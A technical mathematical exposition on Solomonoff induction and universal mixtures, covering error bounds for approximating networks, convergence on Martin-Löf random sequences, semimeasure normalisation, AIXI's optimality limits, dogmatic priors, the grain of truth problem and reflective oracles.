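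The training class consists of the outputs of programs within the limits on length, time and memory, so it is a finite set of strings of at most 256 symbols. Even without a time limit, a program of fixed length with 200 memory cells has only finitely many possible states, so any endless output would eventually repeat. The mixture over this class is computable, and it approaches $M$ only as all the limits go to infinity together.

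The experimenters also changed the weights by drawing programs from a distribution that produced interesting outputs 137 times as often as uniform sampling. They prove that, without the limits, such a change preserves universality under mild conditions. The new mixture equals the one that uniform coin flips would produce on a different universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) places a prior over such universal priors, as an ideal for what a network could learn from this kind of data. This ideal is as uncomputable as $M$.

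### What a low training loss leaves out

A trained network only approximates the mixture, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much this matters. Suppose the network's expected log loss on the training distribution exceeds that of the mixture $\xi$ by at most $\eta$ bits over a whole sequence. If a member $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$ generates the data, the sum of the network's expected squared errors is at most

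$$\frac{e\ln2}{e-1}\left(\log\frac1{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The first term is, up to a constant, the usual bound for the exact mixture. The second can be much larger. With $w_\mu=2^{-20}$ and $\eta=0.01$, the exact mixture has a total squared error of at most 14, while the bound for the network is about 11,500.

The second term reflects errors that can actually occur. For example, a deterministic member's sequence may begin with a string that has probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. If the next 10,485 forecasts along the sequence after this string are replaced by 1/2 and all others are left unchanged, each replacement adds at most one bit to the loss when it is used, which happens with probability at most $2^{-20}$. The expected training loss therefore rises by at most 0.01 bits. But if this member generates the data, each replacement adds 1/2 to the squared error, or about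 5,200 in total. Li and Teng prove that for a mixture over all computable measures, errors of this order are possible for infinitely many members.

The extra squared error, averaged over the members by weight, is only of order $\eta$. A network can therefore do well on typical samples from its training distribution and still do very badly on members that rarely appear there. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that their networks' losses grew with the length of the underlying program. An exact mixture's losses would also grow, because longer programs have less weight, so one cannot tell from this result how much of the loss comes from imperfect training.

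Sampling a rare member more often in training can reduce the predictor's error on it. If the test distribution gives no member more than $C$ times its training weight, Li and Teng bound the average error by a term of order $\log C+C\eta$. Raising the training weight of the members that matter lowers $C$. This supports adding synthetic examples of rare but important tasks.

Showing a member of the class more often in training helps only if the network can learn to predict it. Suppose a pseudorandom generator has weight $2^{-20}$ in the training data and outputs a million bits from a new random seed each time. A network that treats the output as coin flips adds less than one bit to its average training loss, so the failure is easy to overlook. Showing the generator more often makes the failure visible, but if the generator is secure, no amount of training will enable a fast network to predict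 it.

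## How semimeasures and gaps in a class change what its mixture learns

The bound on a mixture's total loss depends only on the weight it gives the true measure. But the other members of the class also affect the forecasts. Two classes that contain the same true measure can give mixtures that behave differently on some sequences, even in the limit.

### Two coins that stay tied

If a class contains only the 1/4 coin and the 3/4 coin, with equal weights, and the data are 010101…, each 0 triples the odds in favor of the 1/4 coin and the next 1 returns them to even.

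| Data so far | Weight of the 1/4 coin | Weight of the 3/4 coin | Forecast of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The forecast alternates between 1/2 and 3/8 forever, and never approaches the 1/4 or the 3/4 that the two members predict.

This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which only guarantees that the forecasts converge with probability 1. If the 1/4 coin generates the data, the first 100 symbols are 0101…01 with probability $(3/16)^{50}$, or about $4.5\cdot10^{-37}$, and the whole infinite sequence has probability zero. The set of all sequences on which this mixture fails to converge also has probability zero.

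Still, convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions without specifying which sequences they are. We might hope that the forecasts converge on every sequence that is typical of the true measure, which requires a definition of "typical" for single sequences.

### Randomness relative to a class

The standard definition is due to Per Martin-Löf. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* for a computable measure $\mu$ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, in the sense used earlier for identifying measures. Levin found an equivalent condition that uses the Solomonoff-Levin mixture $M$. For some constant $c$ and every $n$,

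$$M(x_{1:n})\ \le\ c\,\mu(x_{1:n}).$$

If $\mu$ generates the data, the probability that $M/\mu$ ever exceeds $c$ is at most $1/c$, so the set of random sequences has probability 1. The sequence 0101… is not random for any coin with bias strictly between 0 and 1, because a short program prints it and $M$ gives its prefixes far more probability than the coin does.

Hutter generalised this condition in 2005 by replacing $M$ with the mixture $\xi$ over any countable class. A sequence is then random for $\mu$ relative to $\xi$ if $\xi(x_{1:n})\le c\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ for some $c$ and all $n$, so no member of the class ever assigns the data more than a fixed multiple of the probability that $\mu$ assigns. A mixture over a larger class can detect more patterns, so fewer sequences are random relative to it.

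With the two coins above, 0101… does count as random for the 1/4 coin. After an even number of symbols, both coins and the mixture give the data the same probability, and after an odd number, the mixture gives them 2/3 of the 1/4 coin's probability. By symmetry, the sequence also counts as random for the 3/4 coin. The mixture's predictions can't converge to both 1/4 and 3/4, and on this sequence they converge to neither.

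Hutter's theorem applies to mixtures over a countable class of coins. If the biases are *dense*, meaning that every interval between 0 and 1 contains one, the mixture's forecasts converge to a member's bias on every sequence that is random for that member relative to the mixture. If the class has a gap, meaning two biases strictly between 0 and 1 with no other member between them, the forecasts fail to converge to that member's bias on some such sequence.

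The dense case works because the class contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to any value. Suppose a sequence is random for the 1/4 coin relative to the mixture, but the frequency of ones keeps returning to some other value. Each time it returns, a coin with a bias close to that value assigns the sequence so far a higher probability than the 1/4 coin does, by a factor that grows exponentially with $n$. The ratio $\xi/\mu$ would then be unbounded, which contradicts the assumed randomness. So the frequency of ones must approach 1/4, and all the other coins lose their weight.

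At a gap, we can choose a frequency of ones for which the coins on either side do equally well, and keep the data so close to it that neither coin gets far ahead. For the 1/4 and 3/4 coins, this frequency is 1/2. Adding the fair coin to the class removes this particular failure. After 100 symbols of 0101…, the fair coin gives the data about 1.8 million times the probability that either biased coin does, so the sequence no longer counts as random for the 1/4 coin, and the forecasts approach 1/2. But the new class still has a gap between 1/4 and 1/2, where the two coins do equally well at a frequency of about 0.369. If the count of ones always stays within one of the number this frequency predicts, neither of those two coins gets far ahead.

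Such sequences are more regular than the tosses of any real coin, where the count of ones typically differs from its average by an amount of order $\sqrt n$. A class of coins contains no measure that could detect this regularity. Hutter studied the question because the mixtures in both cases dominate all their members, so dominance alone doesn't determine whether a mixture converges on every random sequence. This applies to $M$ too.

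### $M$ fails on some random sequences

Hutter found a gap in a standard textbook's proof that the forecasts of $M$ converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Such convergence would be natural, since $M$ itself can define Martin-Löf randomness, but the proof assumed that the ratio $M/\mu$ converges on every random sequence. The definition only guarantees that the ratio stays bounded.

Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, proved that the claim is false for some universal semimeasures, even when $\mu$ is a fair coin. They first build a random sequence $\alpha$ one symbol at a time. The $n$-th symbol is 0 if $M$ assigns probability at most $2^{-n}$ to the history followed by 0, and 1 otherwise. In the second case, the history has probability at most $2^{-(n-1)}$ and the history followed by 0 has more than $2^{-n}$, so the history followed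 by 1 has less than $2^{-n}$. Either way $M(\alpha_{1:n})\le2^{-n}$, so $\alpha$ is random for the fair coin with $c=1$.

We next define a semimeasure $\nu$ that predicts $\alpha$ badly without losing much weight. Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that a fair coin produces a sequence that begins with $x$ and comes before $\alpha$ in dictionary order. No program can compute $\alpha$, but the estimates of $\alpha$ only move later in dictionary order as the lower bounds on $M$ rise, so $\nu$ is lower semicomputable.

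Now consider a history $h$ of length $n-1$ after which $\alpha$ continues with 01. Every sequence that begins with $h1$ comes after $\alpha$, so $\nu$ predicts a 0 with certainty. Every sequence that begins with $h00$ comes before $\alpha$, so $\nu(h)$ is at least $2^{-(n+1)}$, a quarter of the most that $M(h)$ can be. Define

$$M'(x)=\tfrac89\,\nu(x)+\tfrac19\,M(x).$$

$M'$ is universal, because it gives every string at least a ninth of its probability under $M$. But after $h$ it gives a 0 probability at least

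$$\frac{8/9}{8/9+4/9}=\frac23,$$

where the correct forecast is 1/2. The pattern 01 starts at about a quarter of all positions in $\alpha$, so the error keeps recurring at a fixed fraction of steps.

This example depends on giving $\nu$ a large weight. Hutter and Muchnik also show that mixing in a suitable semimeasure with arbitrarily small weight can destroy convergence, but in that proof either the original $M$ or the altered one fails, and we don't know which. So it remained possible that some careful choice of weights or universal machine would avoid the problem.

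Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, ruled out that possibility. They proved that for every mixture over all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with positive lower semicomputable weights, there is a sequence that is random for the fair coin but on which the forecast of the actual next symbol doesn't converge to 1/2. The proof uses the same kind of sequence $\alpha$. If the forecasts converged on $\alpha$, one could compress its initial segments by more than a random sequence allows.

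In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to all computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition, so the failures aren't limited to coin flips.

However, these failures occur only on sequences that fail some statistical test that uses a halting oracle. The sequence $\alpha$ is one of them, because a halting oracle suffices to compute it. Kenshi Miyabe proved that every universal semimeasure converges on every *2-random* sequence, meaning one that passes all such tests. The 2-random sequences together have probability 1 under the fair coin. Hutter and Muchnik also show that $M$'s forecasts converge to the truth on some sequences that are not Martin-Löf random, so the set of sequences on which $M$ succeeds neither includes all Martin-Löf random sequences nor consists only of them.

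### A smaller class without this failure

Hutter and Muchnik found a mixture that does converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, for every computable measure. Its class contains all the computable measures but fewer semimeasures than Levin's.

Hutter and Muchnik give the simplest description in the 2004 version of their work, *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*. They go through Levin's list and cut off each semimeasure once it has lost too much probability. If the strings of length $n$ have a total probability above $1-1/n$, their values stay the same, and otherwise they become zero. A measure loses no probability, so it is never cut off. A device that prints nothing with probability 0.1, and otherwise tosses a fair coin forever, has a total of 0.9 at every length, so its values become zero from length 10 on. A program can still list all the truncated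 semimeasures, because it can wait until the lower bounds for length $n$ add up to more than $1-1/n$ before it reports any of them.

The mixture over this list, called $W$, is lower semicomputable. On long strings it differs very little from a mixture over the computable measures alone, since each semimeasure in the list that isn't a measure becomes zero once the strings are long enough. This happens to $\nu$, the semimeasure that misled $M'$, because its total probability is less than one. Scaling $\nu$ up to a measure would not keep it in the mixture. A lower semicomputable measure is computable, and a program that computed the rescaled $\nu$ could be used to compute $\alpha$.

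$W$ and $M$ thus dominate the same computable measures and converge to them with probability 1, but only $W$ converges on all random sequences. $W$ doesn't dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and unlike $M$ it doesn't belong to its own class. Neither limitation seems serious for someone who expects the data to come from a computable measure.

A more practical drawback is how fast the weights shrink. The proof adds the members one at a time and needs up to one bit per member to record which of them are measures. To compensate, Hutter and Muchnik give the $i$-th member weight $i^{-6}2^{-i}$. For the 1,000th measure on the list, this bounds the total log loss by about 1,060 bits, compared with roughly 20 bits plus a constant for $M$. In his 2009 list, Hutter called the speed at which $W$ converges on individual random sequences the major problem left open.

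### Where the missing probability goes

Levin introduced semimeasures so that a program could list the class. The drawback is that $M$'s forecasts for 0 and 1 always sum to less than one. The difference $M(x)-M(x0)-M(x1)$ is the probability that the universal machine prints exactly $x$ and then either halts or runs forever without printing more.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show that this event always keeps a certain share. If $x$ has length $n$, then

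$$\frac{M(x)-M(x0)-M(x1)}{M(x)}\ \ge\ c\,2^{-K(n)},$$

where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the number $n$, and $c$ is a positive constant. To see why, take any program that prints something beginning with $x$. A short wrapper can run it until $n$ symbols have appeared and then stop. The wrapper only has to include a description of $n$, so it lengthens the program by $K(n)$ bits plus a constant.

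The bound is larger when the length is easy to describe. For a typical length of about a million, $2^{-K(n)}$ is at most about one in a million. For $n=2^{20}$ it is at least about 1/400, up to a constant, because the exponent 20 is enough to describe $n$. At least one of the two forecasts must be off by at least half the missing share, so $M$ can't converge faster than this bound allows on any data. Hutter asked whether a similar limit applies to how fast the normalised version converges.

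On data from a computable measure $\mu$, the total cost is nevertheless small. Let $g_t$ be the missing share at step $t$. Normalising $M$ divides each forecast by $1-g_t$, so it lowers the log loss on any sequence by exactly

$$\sum_t\log\frac1{1-g_t}.$$

Because the normalised forecasts can't have a negative expected loss, the expected value of this sum is no larger than the loss of $M$, which is at most $\log(1/w_\mu)$. For a measure with weight $2^{-100}$, the missing probability adds at most 100 bits to the total expected loss over the entire future. The missing share tends to zero with probability 1.

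The missing share doesn't tend to zero on the random sequence $\alpha$, which gives an easier proof that $M$'s forecasts fail on it. Lattimore and Hutter define a semimeasure that equals $M$ along $\alpha$ but assigns probability zero to a 1 wherever $\alpha$ has a 0. Because it assigns the data the same probability as $M$ does, its weight $w$ never changes. If the fair coin has starting weight $u$, then $M$ assigns probability at least $u/2$ to a 1 at every step on $\alpha$, and this semimeasure leaves at least that much probability unassigned wherever $\alpha$ has a 0. The probabilities $M$ assigns to 0 and 1 therefore add up to at most $1-wu/2$ infinitely often.

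Normalisation removes the missing probability but doesn't fix every failure described above. Dividing by a number below one can only raise a forecast, so the normalised $M'$ still assigns probability at least 2/3 to a 0 where the correct probability is 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter's theorems on other universal mixtures concern the forecasts before normalisation, and it seems to be an open question whether normalising them would restore convergence.

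### Two ways to remove it

Normalisation also keeps programs in the mixture that will stop later. For example, a mixture could give equal weight to a fair coin and a device that prints a single 1 and then stops.

| Predictor | Forecast of a 1 at the start | Forecast of a 1 after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| Normalised mixture | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Mixture without the device | 1/2 | 1/2 |

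The normalised mixture still favors a 1 at the start because it includes a device that can't produce an infinite sequence. Normalising assumes at each step only that one more symbol will appear. Someone who is certain that the data will never stop should leave the device out of the mixture from the beginning.

The corresponding version of $M$ leaves out the programs that stop printing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls it the *measure mixture* and credits it to Péter Gács. The forecasts of the normalised $M$ are limit-computable, but programs that eventually stop printing can influence them. The measure mixture removes that influence, but as we saw, its forecasts are not limit-computable, so no algorithm can produce approximations that converge to them.

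### Programs, semimeasures and universality

$M$ can be described as a mixture over deterministic programs or over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, including random ones. The two descriptions agree because, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain, every random process is a mixture of deterministic ones, so including it separately adds nothing new. For example, a deterministic program can imitate the 3/4 coin by reading two fair flips at a time and printing 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise.

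The program must be able to keep reading coin flips forever. Read literally, *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) overstates the result by saying that a mixture over the deterministic computable sequences is as rich as the one over semimeasures. Such a mixture gives all its probability to countably many sequences, which together have probability zero under a fair coin, so it can't dominate the coin. As we saw, its loss can come within a logarithmic term of the coin's, but this excess grows with $n$, while the excess of $M$ stays bounded.

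For programs that read endless coin flips, people had long known that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues prove that they define exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value for the empty string. Each input to a universal machine starts with a code word that selects another machine, which reads the rest of the input. Grouping the inputs by code word turns the universal machine's output distribution $M$ into a weighted sum of semimeasures. Conversely, we can turn any lower semicomputable weights into code words. For example, if a semimeasure has weight 5/8, which is 1/2 + 1/8, its machine gets one code word of length 1 and another of length 3. The next machine gets other code words, chosen so that no code word begins with another.

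The choice between programs and semimeasures therefore makes no difference to what the mixture learns. But a lower semicomputable semimeasure can dominate all the others without being such a mixture. Wood and colleagues take a universal semimeasure $\delta$, set the probability of each first symbol to exactly 1/2, and halve the values of $\delta$ on all longer strings. The result is still universal, but it isn't a mixture, because every mixture must have some missing probability at the first step and this semimeasure has none.

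Their example makes the same forecasts as $\delta$ from the third symbol on, so it fails on the same random sequences. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows that no universal mixture converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it doesn't cover other universal semimeasures. They asked for a universal semimeasure that differs from a mixture in some less trivial way. Nobody seems to have found one that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, or proved that none exists.

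## Classes of environments for an agent that acts, including copies of itself

The previous sections assumed that forecasts don't affect the data. An agent's actions change what it observes next, so each hypothesis in its class must describe what would follow from every possible action. The environments in a class can then be easy to predict even though no agent can act well in all of them. If an environment includes other agents, the class must also contain hypotheses that describe those agents.

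### Environments and AIXI

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An *environment* $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ of the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Each percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. For any fixed sequence of actions, an environment is therefore a measure over percepts, or a semimeasure if the percepts can stop. A mixture over a class of environments is again a weighted sum:

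$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

The actions are only inputs, so they don't count as evidence for or against any environment.

A *policy* chooses each action on the basis of the history. The *mixture agent* for a class uses the policy with the highest expected reward under the mixture, which over $m$ steps is

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_1+\dots+r_m)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

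where $r_t$ is the reward in $e_t$. The formula averages over percepts and maximises over actions in the order in which they occur. If the agent never stops, a discount gives later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI as a policy that is optimal for a mixture over all lower semicomputable environments. This class is Levin's class with actions as an extra input.

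A mixture agent needs no separate rule for exploring, because its formula already assigns a value to information. For example, suppose lever A always pays 1/2, while lever B always pays 1 in one environment, which has weight 0.3, and always pays 0 in another, which has weight 0.7. With two rounds to play, pulling A twice earns 1. Pulling B first, and then whichever lever is better, earns 0.3 · 2 + 0.7 · 1/2 = 0.95 on average, so the agent pulls A twice. With three rounds, trying B first earns 0.3 · 3 + 0.7 · 1 = 1.6 on average, compared with 1.5 for always pulling A, so the agent tries B.

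### Good predictions without good actions

In the game with two rounds, the agent forecasts every reward correctly, but if lever B is better, it never finds out. The convergence theorem for prediction still holds, but only for percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns the value of its own policy but does not, in general, learn the value of actions it avoids.

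An irreversible choice creates a worse problem. Consider two environments in which the first action determines every later reward.

| First action | Reward at every step in environment 1 | Reward at every step in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

This class is trivial to predict, since a mixture with equal weights loses one bit on the first reward and nothing afterwards. But a policy that goes left with probability $p$ has an average reward of $p$ in environment 1 and $1-p$ in environment 2, while an agent that knows the environment gets 1 in either. Every policy therefore falls short by at least 1/2 forever in at least one of the two environments, because the agent learns which environment it is in only after making the choice that determines its average reward.

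Leike and Hutter call the two outcomes heaven and hell. Both environments are computable, so every class that contains all computable environments has this problem.

### If any policy can succeed, the mixture agent does

No agent can succeed in every class, but Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proves that the mixture agent succeeds wherever success is possible. He calls a policy *self-optimizing* for a class if its average reward over $m$ steps approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as $m$ grows. (The policy may depend on $m$.) If a class has any self-optimizing policy, its mixture agent is self-optimizing too, whatever positive weights it uses.

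The proof resembles the one for prediction. A policy's expected reward under the mixture is the weighted average of its expected rewards in the members. Suppose that some policy falls short of the best possible total reward in environment $\nu$ by $\Delta_\nu$. The mixture agent maximises the weighted average, so its own weighted shortfall is at most $\sum_\nu w_\nu\Delta_\nu$. No shortfall is negative, so we can drop every environment except the true one, $\mu$, which gives

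$$\text{shortfall of the mixture agent in }\mu\ \le\ \frac1{w_\mu}\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\Delta_\nu .$$

If every $\Delta_\nu/m$ tends to zero, so does the right-hand side divided by $m$.

The weights matter much more for an agent than for a predictor. In prediction, a weight of $w_\mu$ adds at most $\log(1/w_\mu)$ bits to the loss, whereas the agent's bound contains the factor $1/w_\mu$. Suppose some policy has an average shortfall of $m^{-1/3}$ in every environment and the true environment has weight $2^{-20}$. A predictor would lose at most 20 bits, but the bound on the agent's average shortfall is $2^{20}m^{-1/3}$. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is uninformative until $m$ exceeds $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$ steps.

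Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a *Markov decision process*, the next percept depends only on the last percept and the current action. It is *ergodic* if some policy visits every possible percept infinitely often, so no mistake is permanent. One simple policy succeeds in all of these environments. Over a total of $m$ steps, it acts at random for the first $m^{2/3}$, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. If $m$ is a million, it explores for 10,000 steps, which gives up at most 1% of the possible reward, and its estimates have errors of about 0.01, up to constants that depend on the environment. By the theorem, the mixture agent for any countable class of ergodic processes is therefore self-optimizing. One such class is all ergodic processes with rational transition probabilities.

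Hutter proves a second version for discounted rewards, which compares the agent's expected future reward with the best still possible from its current position. By this standard, an agent that has entered hell is already optimal, because nothing it does can increase its reward. The two environments in the table therefore pass the second test, although they fail the first.

The class of all computable environments fails even the second test. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 1/2 and lever B gives 0, except that in environment $k$ lever B gives 1 from step $k$ on. A deterministic policy that eventually stops trying B when it gives no reward misses the improvement in some environment $k$. A policy that keeps trying B forever loses reward on each trial in the environment where B never improves. If each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, each of these trials loses a fixed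 share of the remaining value, so the policy's value never converges to the best possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that the relative theorem doesn't apply to AIXI's class, since no policy meets the theorem's condition there.

The example also shows why the discount matters. With a constant discount factor, an agent never becomes patient enough for the reward lost in a trial to be negligible. Hutter's result for ergodic processes therefore requires the ratio of successive discounts to approach 1, as it does when the reward at step $k$ is weighted by $1/k^2$.

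### Pareto optimality becomes trivial in a large class

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proves that the mixture agent is Pareto optimal in any class. A policy that improved on it in this way would have a higher weighted average reward, but the mixture agent already has the highest.

Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that ignores all its percepts. If a policy $\sigma$ does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment, the two must take different actions after some history $h$. The class also contains an environment that produces the percepts in $h$ as long as the agent's actions match those in $h$. If the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ takes, all later rewards are 1, and otherwise they are all 0. In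 this environment $\pi$ does better than $\sigma$.

The new environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since a program for it has to store only one finite history and one action. The environment needs only finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes.

In a class where lever A always gives more reward than lever B, a policy that pulls B is not Pareto optimal. The criterion excludes no policy when the class is large enough to contain, for each kind of behavior, an environment that rewards it. Enlarging the class does little harm to a predictor, but it can leave an agent with only the weights as grounds for preferring one policy to another.

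The weights can also do a great deal of harm. Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* for any computable policy $\pi$. Let $\xi$ be any mixture of the kind AIXI uses. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure from $\pi$. This environment is already in AIXI's class, so we only have to increase its weight. The new mixture is

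$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac\varepsilon2\,\xi .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the environment $\nu$ has 10/11 of the total weight. The agent can then expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from departing from $\pi$, so it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Following $\pi$ never produces evidence against $\nu$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probabilities on that path.

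For example, suppose the reward is 1 for each correctly guessed bit and $\pi$ guesses only every third bit correctly. With this prior, AIXI does the same, although tossing a coin would get half the bits right. The mixture still predicts well, in that the agent correctly expects to earn 1/3. Leike and Hutter note that ergodic Markov decision processes are an exception if the agent becomes more and more patient, which is consistent with Hutter's theorem. An agent that considers only the next reward also avoids the problem, because no later punishment can deter it.

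Another remedy is to randomize the agent's choices. *Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for every environment in a countable class, the expected future reward of Thompson sampling approaches the best still possible, in the mean. This guarantee covers only histories that Thompson sampling itself produces. Hutter's theorem for discounted rewards needs a policy that does well after the mixture agent's own history, so the guarantee doesn't imply that the mixture agent succeeds. An agent that uses Thompson sampling can also still walk into a trap. The thesis also shows that if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes, the total reward lost by Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the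 number of steps.

### The grain of truth problem

When two agents interact, each is part of the other's environment, so the convergence theorem for an agent's own percepts requires its class to cover an environment that includes the other agent. AIXI's class does not cover that environment when the other agent is a second AIXI. The class contains the mixture $\xi$, but choosing the best action under $\xi$ is harder than computing $\xi$. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, AIXI is not even limit-computable, although some agents that come arbitrarily close to its expected reward are.

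This is the *grain of truth problem* at the top of Hutter's 2009 list. He suspected that for most classes, and perhaps all, the mixture agent lies outside the class. Adding the agent to the class changes the mixture and therefore the agent, and the new agent may lie outside the enlarged class.

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player chooses a best response to what they expect, and their expectations contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. (A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies such that no player gains by changing only their own. In an *$\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium*, no player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by doing so.) By the Blackwell-Dubins theorem,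 each player's forecasts of the whole future converge to the truth. A best response to nearly correct forecasts is then nearly a best response to the actual strategies.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a class that works for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. The strategy $\pi_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class consists of $\pi_0,\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ and $\pi_\infty$, which defects only after the opponent has.

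Against such opponents, the first defection ends cooperation for good. A player therefore only has to choose when to defect, and benefits from doing so one step before the opponent does. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best response is to cooperate up to some step and defect from then on, which is also a strategy in the class. Two such players eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever.

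Adding a single strategy, *tit for tat*, breaks this. It cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so it resumes cooperating after the opponent does. A patient player who has defected may now want to cooperate once to test whether the opponent will do the same. Cooperating while the opponent defects loses 1 point, but if the opponent plays tit for tat, the player earns 3 points instead of 1 in each later round. A strategy that defects, tests and then responds to the result is not in the class. We could add it too, but players would then need to respond to opponents who run such tests.

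### Why large classes seemed impossible

John Nachbar (1997, 2005) and Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved that a class with a grain of truth cannot have certain properties all at once. In *matching pennies*, a game that illustrates this kind of conflict, each player chooses a side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match.

Suppose the first player uses a deterministic strategy $s$ that is a best response to a mixture over a class, and the class contains an opponent who works out what $s$ will do and chooses the other side. Against this opponent, $s$ loses every round. Because the opponent has positive weight in the mixture, the first player's forecasts converge to the truth, and the player comes to expect to lose every round. Tossing a fair coin would win half the rounds against any opponent, which contradicts the assumption that $s$ is a best response.

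This is another form of the diagonal argument. The contradiction arises only if the strategy is deterministic, because reversing the outcome of a fair coin gives another fair coin. A large class might therefore have a grain of truth if its best responses randomise in the right places and it contains no deterministic versions of them.

### What a reflective oracle answers

Leike and colleagues build such a class with a *reflective oracle*, introduced by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*. Like the halting oracle, it is imaginary. The programs that call it can also toss coins. A question to the oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and it asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program $T$ may itself call the same oracle. The rules for binary outputs are:

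- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers 1.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the oracle answers 0.
- In all other cases it may answer either way, or choose its answer at random with any fixed probability.

For a program that always produces an output, the third rule applies only when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$.

The oracle needs this freedom because a program can query it about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and the second rule would require the answer 0. If it always answered 0, the program would always output 1, and the first rule would require the answer 1. If the oracle instead answers 1 with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. Unless $1-q$ is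 exactly 1/2, one of the first two rules forces a definite answer, which leads to the same contradiction. So $q$ must be 1/2, and then the third rule applies.

If the program instead queries the oracle with the threshold 0.3, the same reasoning gives $1-q=0.3$, so the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle's outputs must be consistent for all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that a reflective oracle exists.

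The third rule also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for every $p$ below 0.3 and 0 for every $p$ above 0.5, but its answers in between are unrestricted. By asking about different values of $p$, another program can locate the point where the answers change and use the expected value of that point, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, as the probability of a 1. This turns every semimeasure that such a program defines into a measure. It doesn't require knowing whether the program would have stopped, and the oracle doesn't reveal this.

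### Why an ordinary program can approximate the oracle

A reflective oracle is not computable, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. They construct it by searching through finite approximations.

We number all possible questions. A *partial oracle* of level $k$ assigns to each of the first $k$ questions a probability of answering 1, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. To test it, we run each program in these questions for $k$ steps, using the partial oracle to answer its calls. We stop the program if it calls the oracle on a later question, and we allow for rounding errors by letting each call fail with a small probability. This gives lower bounds on the program's output probabilities. If a lower bound already shows that an answer breaks one of the first two rules, we reject the partial oracle.

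A partial oracle that always answers 1 fails the test for the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer, once $k$ is large enough for the program to finish. The simulated program then outputs 0 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 0.

At each level, the search adds one question to the current partial oracle and makes its answers more precise, and it backtracks if no extension passes the test. Each level has only finitely many candidates, although level 10 has $1025^{10}$, or about $10^{30}$. The search can't run out of candidates, because at least one reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test. The candidate at each level therefore changes only finitely often, and the answers converge. The limit satisfies the rules, since any violation would show up in the lower bounds at some finite level.

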